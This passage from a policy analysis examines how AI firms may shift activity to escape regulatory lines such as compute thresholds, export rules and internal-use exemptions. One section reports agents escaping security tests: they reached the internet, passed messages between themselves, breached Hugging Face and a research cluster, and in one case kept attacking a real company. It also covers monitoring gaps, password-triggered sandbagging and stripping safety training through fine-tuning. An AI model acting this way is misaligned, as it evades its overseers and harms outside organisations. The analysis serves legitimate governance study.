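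A January 2026 rule had already required applicants for some chip licences to list their remote users in China and several other countries, according to the Federal Register. That requirement did not apply to data centres whose chips needed no licence. Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier rentals were legal. If BIS is right that some of them were already illegal, part of what looks like migration was unpunished violations.

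### What has happened since

BIS had been studying the rental channel since at least August 2026, when Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented chips overseas. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. Four days before the rule came out, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity in case Washington tightened its rules. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad* (2026) points out that the story relied on three unnamed people. If the rush was real, it complicates any before-and-after comparison, because some of the renting just before the rule happened only because firms expected tighter rules.

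The price of renting an Nvidia B300, a newer chip than the H100, fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). That period includes two weeks before BIS issued the rule, and a fair test of the rule's effect would compare Asian prices with American ones over the same weeks. Asian data centres are looking for American customers, or "trying to broker it into the US", as the head of the price tracker Liquid Compute said in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). If they succeed, the chips will stay in use and only the customers will change, which is what BIS wanted.

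SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This is the largest estimate of the rule's effect, but delayed contracts may resume if the data centres get licences. BIS did not say how much computing power it expected the rule to affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

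The causes of the delays at Chinese developers are also hard to determine. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. Most of the delay came before the chip rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused it, though the source said the rule could push the release into 2027.

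Distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, is one way around a shortage of chips. Chinese organisations have found increasingly sophisticated ways to distil American models, partly to offset the chip restrictions, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Chinese-made chips are a slower alternative. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to hurt in the short term and to give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. A study that tracked only rented chips would miss both distillation and Chinese chip development.

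### Which models fall under the compute thresholds

A shortage of chips also keeps some models below the thresholds in AI laws, which makes it harder to tell whether any developer stays below on purpose. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. A rough estimate needs two numbers, which are the parameters that work on each token (a word or part of a word) and the number of tokens in the training data. Each active parameter takes about six operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error:

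operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over 10²⁵ (EU)? | Over 10²⁶ (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GLM-5.4 (2026), illustration | 37.5 billion | 20 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
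| GLM-5.5 (unreleased), illustration | 150 billion | 20 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

DeepSeek and Meta published the figures for their models. The GLM rows use the total sizes reported in The Business Times, 750 billion parameters for GLM-5.4 and roughly 3 trillion for GLM-5.5, and assume that 5% of parameters are active for each token. With twice as many active parameters and twice as much training data, GLM-5.4 would also exceed the EU threshold. The formula also omits training after the main run, which can be substantial and which the EU counts.

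Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, a model below the European threshold can perform as well as one above it. But Z.AI's difficulties are reportedly due to American safeguards and scarce chips, not European law.

A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, would probably perform almost identically to one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵. The extra training would take 2,000 H100s about a month. Only the developer of the larger model has to notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act makes the threshold slightly flexible, because a developer over it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model under it as posing systemic risk.

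### Four routes to a strong model under a threshold

A developer can stay under a training-compute threshold without settling for a weaker model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, which means training it further on selected material. It can build in components from existing models, or expand a small trained model into a larger one instead of starting from scratch. It can also use more computing power when the model runs, for example by having it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer.

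The laws already close part of this gap. A recital of the EU Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data towards the total, and California counts any further training a developer does on an earlier model. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and California's law applies. Compute is harder to count when a developer reuses someone else's model, because the second developer may not know how much the first one used.

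Developers can also make a model more capable by using more computation when it runs, which adds nothing to the training total. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes up the difference at run time. This is a possibility, not a measured result. If a model needs a hundred attempts per question, every answer costs a hundred times as much for as long as the model is used. That would be too expensive for a free chatbot but might suit a company that wants a few very good answers, such as a laboratory using the model for its own research.

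Ansari's September 2026 comparison covers only the EU Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary code. None of them attaches duties to the computing power used to run a model. BIS has since introduced a partial exception, a November rule that limits rented computing power whether the customer trains a model or runs one, though it puts the duty on the chip supplier and the data centre.

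Developers now spend far more on running models than they did a few years ago. But they have a good commercial reason, since models that work longer on a problem give better answers. Without evidence about motive, this growth is weak evidence of migration, as is the growth of California's driverless miles.

Bunching, meaning a cluster of models just below the 10²⁵ threshold, would be better evidence of avoidance, but nobody has shown any. It would be hard to detect because most leading developers don't publish their training compute, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Such estimates couldn't reliably distinguish a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations from one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3 is a poor example of avoidance, because a developer trying to stay just under the threshold would have no reason to stop at a third of it.

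Critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree mainly about how well compute tracks risk. Ansari cites Hooker's argument that the relationship is unstable, which would make a threshold a poor cutoff even if no developer tried to avoid it. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want governments to be able to change both the threshold's value and the metric it uses.

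### Why developers publish weights

Chinese companies including Moonshot and Z.AI have published their models' weights. The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and trail the best American closed models by some months. The gap may grow, since *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chip restrictions and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

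Developers give commercial and cultural reasons for publishing their models. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away would not undercut its revenue. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview the same year that open source was more cultural than commercial and helped to attract talent. These statements are weak evidence against a legal motive, because a company that published models to avoid legal paperwork would be unlikely to say so.

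The release dates are more convincing evidence that the EU's rules did not prompt companies to publish model weights. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, well over a year after Meta and DeepSeek had started publishing weights. OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first large ones in years, three days after the duties began. A plot of releases against the law would show a jump there, but OpenAI had announced its plan that March, and it still had to write documentation for its closed models.

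Many open-weight models can't use the EU exemption. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users, and Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Llama 3.1 405B would also be excluded because its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Small developers that publish everything they build may qualify, but they would probably publish without the exemption too.

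The United States came closer to creating a real incentive to release models openly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models but not on those of open ones. A company could have needed a licence to store a closed model's weights in a foreign data centre, but not an open model's. This would have been a much larger benefit than the EU's saving on paperwork, and a good test of whether exemptions lead companies to release open models. But BIS never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control.

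### Licences that keep Europeans out

Some developers have responded to European law by restricting use of their models in Europe. Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 gives people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. People in the EU may still use finished products that contain the models, so a French customer can use an American app built on Llama 4, but a French start-up may not build one. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea.

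The AI Act may not have caused this. In 2024, shortly after a dispute with the Irish data-protection regulator over training on Europeans' posts, Meta said it was holding back multimodal models because European regulation was unpredictable. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act but has strict data-protection law, which suggests that Tencent also had privacy rules in mind. Either way, European law probably moved some development elsewhere, and the open-source exemption did not stop it.

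Such a licence can also shift duties to another company. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly bars its model from the EU market and another company builds it into a product for that market anyway, that company counts as the model's provider and would have to supply documentation for a model it did not train.

### Who answers for a modified download

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a downloaded model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only what it changed. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, while a company that adapts the model to answer questions about insurance might use a thousandth of that or less. Almost all modifiers therefore have no duties as model providers, though they may still have duties for the product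 they sell.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A modifier of DeepSeek-V3 that couldn't estimate the total would face a limit of about 3.3 × 10²² instead of 1.1 × 10²⁴, so modifiers have a reason to make the estimate.

The one-third rule spares small companies, but it doesn't account for what the modification does. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics processor and less than $200. This would be far less than a third of the original compute, yet it changed the model's risk more than many expensive modifications would. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, while controls on the platform that hosts it can survive. Someone who runs the modified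 model on their own computers avoids those controls too.

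## Incident reports from testing and internal use

A developer gives up control over how people use a model when it publishes the weights. It retains that control if it keeps the model inside the company, but it often gives the model more freedom there than it would allow in a product. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported that their models had got into other organisations' computers during security tests.

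### How internal systems differ from public ones

Developers restrict their public models by training them to refuse harmful requests, filtering their outputs and banning certain uses. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, because refusals make a model less useful for research. Kwon and Casper explain that companies accept the extra risk because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers.

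Internal systems can also do more than public ones. A customer's chatbot can't run code on the developer's servers, but an internal research agent may be able to read the company's private code, edit experiments and launch training runs. Staff can rewrite its instructions, and it may direct other AI systems with little human supervision. A careless or malicious employee could therefore do more damage with it than a customer could with the public product.

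Public products usually change in numbered versions because customers depend on them. An internal system can change every week, so the quarterly summaries that state laws require can quickly go out of date.

Outsiders see very little of what happens in testing and internal use. Customers complain about a public product, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the developer wants them to. With an internal system, a regulator knows only what the company discloses. Kwon and Casper contrast this with US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans before testing starts.

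These differences don't prove that internal use is riskier overall. A company has far fewer employees than customers, knows who its employees are, and can shut down an internal system at once.

### How much internal use there is

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, used that figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. (Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps.) The calculation, which some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with, assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

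For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR then had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period.

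The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that is right, customers do not see one of the most consequential uses of Anthropic's models.

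Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. The missing material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened, but it noted that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised the redactions. For an earlier report on the risks of internal agents, METR tested models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company decided which non-public evidence about itself METR could publish.

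Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

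METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic both set that threshold and judged whether its models had crossed it, which is self-classification, as with New York's employers. An estimate just under the threshold isn't proof of avoidance, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

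### Agents that got out of their tests

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. During the training, agents running on these models found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either for many of the experiments. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected software without realising what the agents had been using it for.

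The company then resumed a test of how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks regained internet access and searched for solutions. Over several days they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement two days later.

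The models lacked the instructions and control software that surround ChatGPT. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that adding them could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The company was already monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in the original test. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

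In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It kept attacking after working out that the company was real. In another case, an internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for these tests and says they would have blocked the attacks.

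Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, apparently treating them as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that is not an accident rate for internal use because Anthropic reviewed only security tests in which a model could have reached the internet, and the task in such tests is to break into something. Anthropic's earliest breaches happened in April, and it found them on 24 July, a day after it started looking. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on which companies search their records, and a company that has reported none may not have looked.

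### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The OpenAI and Anthropic breaches happened before that date, although the duties had already applied for almost a year.

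In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so safety research could catch up. A Commission spokesperson, asked about the proposal, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission had by then sent developers of advanced models its first formal requests for information, which covered security, external testing and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape.

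Euronews reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

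### Whether the Act reaches a test

The Commission holds that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, a period that includes testing. It seems to have applied this reading already. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a report required under the Act about another escape in May, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

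Several lawyers disagree. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moments when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. A model still in testing may not have reached either point, so Gori says that using the AI Office's powers on it "raises complex interpretive questions". According to Constantin, other lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption excludes testing altogether. They can cite Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which exclude scientific research and most work before release.

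The answer may differ between models in the same incident. OpenAI's first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026), distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from a "pre-release" model, which suggests that Sol was already on the market. OpenAI later said that Sol agents had copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The Commission's lifecycle argument is strongest for a model like Sol, because the developer can hardly say it was never placed on the market, and weakest for the research model that led the intrusion, which OpenAI says it never meant to release.

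The exclusion for work before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that the test lost its exemption when it reached Hugging Face. That argument is weak, because OpenAI and Anthropic set out to run simulations and reached real systems by accident. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is a more promising argument. The developer might then have to answer for not foreseeing what its model could do, even if the test itself was exempt.

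Even if the Commission wins this argument, some of its powers are poorly suited to the case. It can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the model that led the Hugging Face intrusion was never on that market, and OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can always say it has shut one model down and is using a different one. Both companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident, and Pandit suggests checking whether they have kept their commitments under it.

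### Why the exemption probably did not cause the tests

The breaches would be evidence of migration only if the rules' scope had led the companies to run the tests internally, which is unlikely. Developers test a model's ability to attack computers before release because they need to know which safeguards to build. Anthropic started doing so in February 2025, six months before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began and before any of the American state laws existed. The companies also had a technical reason to remove the safeguards, since they wanted to measure the most a model could do.

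The EU's AI Act may have increased the number of internal tests that an agent could escape from. A company that sells a model with systemic risk in Europe has to test it for dangerous capabilities, which means running it.

For the net-harm formula, the incidents are evidence about the risk in an exempt space but provide almost no evidence about the share of activity that moved there. The reverse is true of Uber's case in Arizona.

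An exemption could also affect how carefully a company does something it would have done anyway. OpenAI had monitors that would have caught the agents but did not run them on this test. A clear legal duty might have led it to run them. But since January 2026, California's law has required the largest developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly fall under it, and their agents still got out. OpenAI began requiring monitoring for such tests after the breach, before any regulator is known to have ordered it.

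### What migration would look like

One sign would be longer gaps between internal use and release once a law took effect. At least one developer, Anthropic, has such a gap. Its August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for its Mythos 5 model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company might be holding Model 2 back because it is specialised for internal work, because it is too dangerous to release, or because releasing it would help competitors catch up. None of these guesses involves regulation.

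Longer release delays in late 2026 would be hard to interpret, because customers would see the same delay whether a security failure or a law caused it. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Amodei's call for a slower pace would also delay releases if companies acted on it.

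Another sign would be a company relabelling a product as research. In its first statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI referred to "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it described the same model as "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. The new description would help OpenAI more in a dispute about whether the EU Act applies. But it may also be more accurate, since "pre-release" can loosely mean any model that is not on sale, and OpenAI described the model's purpose the same way in its later account. A dated plan from before the breach, such as a release schedule or a budget for running the model for customers, would settle the question.

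Migration could also show up as heavier internal use. Anthropic's staff use AI much more than they did, but this is ordinary growth rather than a response to the EU duties. Although the acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025, two months after the duties took effect, METR attributes most of it to AI that has become useful for research, and a company would use such tools whatever the law required.

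A better test would compare growth in use by staff and customers. Suppose that after a law took effect, a developer's staff used three times as much computing power for its coding agents, while customers' use of the same agents doubled. Demand for a better tool would explain the doubling, and the law might explain some of the rest. If both had tripled, demand would explain the whole increase. The comparison is imperfect because AI researchers may find more uses for a coding agent than customers do.

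Comparing developers would be harder than comparing counties in the mortgage studies. The EU and state laws cover nearly all the companies that train the largest models, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with. Smaller developers may also behave differently for reasons unrelated to the laws, such as releasing models sooner because they need the revenue.

The companies hold the dates and usage figures for these tests, and the confidential summaries that California receives don't have to include them. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. To measure migration, an assessor would need a similar breakdown of computing power between staff and customers, from before and after a law took effect.

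## Ways of drawing lines that reduce migration

A firm moves to the exempt side of a line when its switching cost plus the value it loses is less than the burden it escapes. Lawmakers can therefore reduce migration by making the move harder or by narrowing the difference in burden between the two sides. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from outside AI, because AI laws are too new to have much of a record.

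### Covering the function instead of the technology

A rule that names a technology gives firms a reason to get the same result with a different one. When the EU regulated genetically engineered crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals instead. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the substitute crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier. They recommend that AI rules generally cover what people use a system for and how it affects them, so that firms can't avoid the rules by changing technique.

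New York's 2025 law on "buy now, pay later" loans defines them by what they pay for, whereas federal law counts instalments. The evidence that such definitions reduce migration is mostly indirect, because it consists of cases where narrower definitions failed.

Their drawback is that they can cover too much. Until March 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have regulated AI systems that make decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It would have required the systems' developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that a company might have owed an assessment for advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives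 this example for a small business, which the bill would have exempted, but the same reasoning applies to larger businesses.

Rules about use also don't cover harm that happens before anyone uses a product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the model leading the intrusion had no customers at the time. Wang and colleagues accept rules based on technical features, such as training compute, under three conditions: rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They give nuclear safety as an example, because a regulator can't wait for a meltdown before acting.

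### Reporting on both sides of the line

A light reporting duty on exempt firms slightly narrows the gap in regulatory burden, but its main benefit is that regulators can see which activity has moved. For example, the mortgage records behind Buchak and colleagues' estimates came from both banks and non-banks.

The same records show that non-banks kept gaining share while both kinds of lender were reporting, so the reporting duty made the migration measurable but did not stop it.

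The information firms report matters as much as which firms report it. Mortgage records count all the loans, so researchers can calculate shares. The federal crash-reporting order doesn't collect mileage, so researchers can't calculate crash rates from its data alone. Similarly, to make incident rates calculable, an AI developer would need to report how much computing power its staff and its customers use, as well as its incidents.

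Bommasani and colleagues argue that incident reporting costs firms relatively little, because firms report only when something goes wrong. Reports on the volume of activity cost firms something every quarter. Reporting also costs governments money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably far larger. They also cite evidence that few people file some kinds of mandatory report, such as those on reactions to vaccines. They suggest starting with a short list of tightly defined harms and protecting those who report from some penalties.

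### Duties that rise in steps

Splitting a duty into steps makes each notch smaller. In the theory section's example, a duty costing 120 applies to firms with more than 50 employees, each extra employee is worth 20 to the firm, and firms that would otherwise employ 51 to 55 stop at 50. If the lawmaker splits the duty into four parts costing 30 each, which start above 50, 60, 70 and 80 employees, a firm that would employ 51 still stops at 50. A firm that would employ 52 now hires all 52, because stopping at 50 would lose it 40 and save it only 30. With one firm at each size, the single threshold reduces employment by 15 jobs and the four steps reduce it by 4.

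This weakens protection for the public, because a firm with 70 employees now has to meet half of the duty instead of all of it.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, added a middle category of firm. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* (2026). Small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees, already had lighter versions of some duties. The amendments extend these to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. The trade group ACT lobbied for this because many of its members will outgrow the small-firm category long before they can afford a large company's compliance department, according to its *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026).

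Most of this change moves the notch to a higher headcount instead of splitting it into smaller steps. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new category gets the same kinds of relief that small firms had, including simpler documentation and lighter expectations for quality management. Only the caps on fines differ between the two categories, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A growing firm still faces a jump in costs at 750 employees, though by then it can spread them over more revenue.

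Japan's fuel-economy standard changed in steps as vehicle weight increased, and Ito and Sallee found cars bunching at those steps. Replacing a single threshold with several steps shortens the distance that firms move, but it creates more points where they gain by moving. Only a duty that rises smoothly, such as a fee proportional to size, removes the jumps. Audits can't be scaled this way, but a regulator could vary their frequency, requiring one every five years from a mid-sized firm and every year from a large one.

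### Choosing what to measure

How well a threshold works depends on the quantity it uses. Bommasani and colleagues, whose California report informed the state's approach to frontier AI, group the options by whether they describe the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself or its effect on the public. They advise starting from the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers worry about cyberattacks, for example, a test of the model's hacking ability fits better than the developer's headcount.

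They then give three practical criteria. Determination time is when anyone can know the quantity. Measurability is how hard it is to measure and how far people agree on the method. External verifiability is whether outsiders can check it. They cite the New York hiring law as a warning about rules that let firms decide alone whether they are covered. Commenting on a draft, Arnold and Bernardo (2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*) proposed four more criteria: how closely the quantity tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clearly firms can predict whether the rule covers them, and how well it will work over time.

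| Quantity | When it is known | Who could check it | How a developer might stay under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Whoever supplies the chips | Use more computing power when the model runs, or distil a larger model |
| Results of capability tests | After training | Anyone with access who can rerun the tests | Pick convenient tests, or train the model to underperform |
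| Number of users | After release | Hosting companies, but nobody can count private copies | Keep the model internal |
| Spending on AI research | When the company sets its budget | Auditors | Split the spending between companies |

Yew and colleagues cite an experiment showing that models can be made to underperform on purpose. Researchers trained versions of GPT-4 and Claude whose test scores depended on whether the prompt contained a password. Yew and colleagues compare these models to Volkswagen's cars, which cut their emissions during official tests.

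No quantity in the table does well on every criterion. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called training compute the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Four months later OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power at run time, and training compute doesn't count that power. Arnold and Bernardo reply that training compute still matters because, when two models use the same computing power at run time, the one with more training tends to do better. Both points are sound and support the California report's advice to use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter for deciding which models get a closer look.

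### Letting the regulator reach below the threshold

Firms have less reason to stay just under a threshold if doing so doesn't guarantee lighter treatment. For example, the European Commission can designate general-purpose models below the AI Act's compute threshold for stricter treatment. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission may consider, including the model's size, training data, cost, energy use and test results, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses.

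In the theory section's example, 60 percent of firms move to avoid a burden of 120. If firms expected a 50 percent chance of designation after moving, the burden they expected to avoid would fall to 60, and only 30 percent would move. The power to designate firms could therefore reduce migration even if the regulator rarely used it, as long as firms believed it might.

There is some evidence from American finance. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let a council of regulators designate large non-banks for supervision by the Federal Reserve. The council designated GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm, in 2013. GE then sold most of the business, and the council lifted the designation in 2016. GE Capital's risk shrank, but GE had other reasons to leave lending after the crisis, and the buyers took over many of the loans.

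The insurer MetLife fought its designation instead. In 2016 a federal judge struck it down, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. Designation is slow and open to challenge, and firms have more trouble planning when they can't predict whether a regulator will designate them.

Arnold and Bernardo suggest ways to limit that uncertainty, such as scheduled reviews and a clause stating the limits of the regulator's authority. For example, a law could extend future updates "only to those models that represent the most advanced models to date" in some field, or that materially raise a specified risk. The EU already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission can change the compute threshold itself, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. California's law only requires the state to reassess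 its definitions each year.

A definition that depends on the best current models updates automatically, but a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until rivals release theirs. US agencies also have less freedom than the Commission to interpret a definition broadly. The Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, and it expects agencies to have clear authority from Congress to decide major questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses both limits.

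### Regulating the company

If duties apply to the company as a whole, it can't escape them by training a smaller model or keeping a model internal. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for this approach. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

One argument against model-based rules is that training compute is hard to measure. A regulator has to decide whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data, failed training runs, and any learning a model does after release. Companies could exploit these choices, and states might make different ones. A compute threshold can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at maths and coding in 2024, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

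They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own a capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has this knowledge, and combining the two could be dangerous even if neither is dangerous alone.

Company-level rules also avoid the question of when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is building. This would help with internal systems that change every week.

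California, New York and Illinois have adopted part of this approach. Their heavier duties apply only to developers that have high revenue and have trained a model above the compute threshold. Revenue is a poorer test than spending for covering developers that use their models only internally, because a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing would not face the heavier duties.

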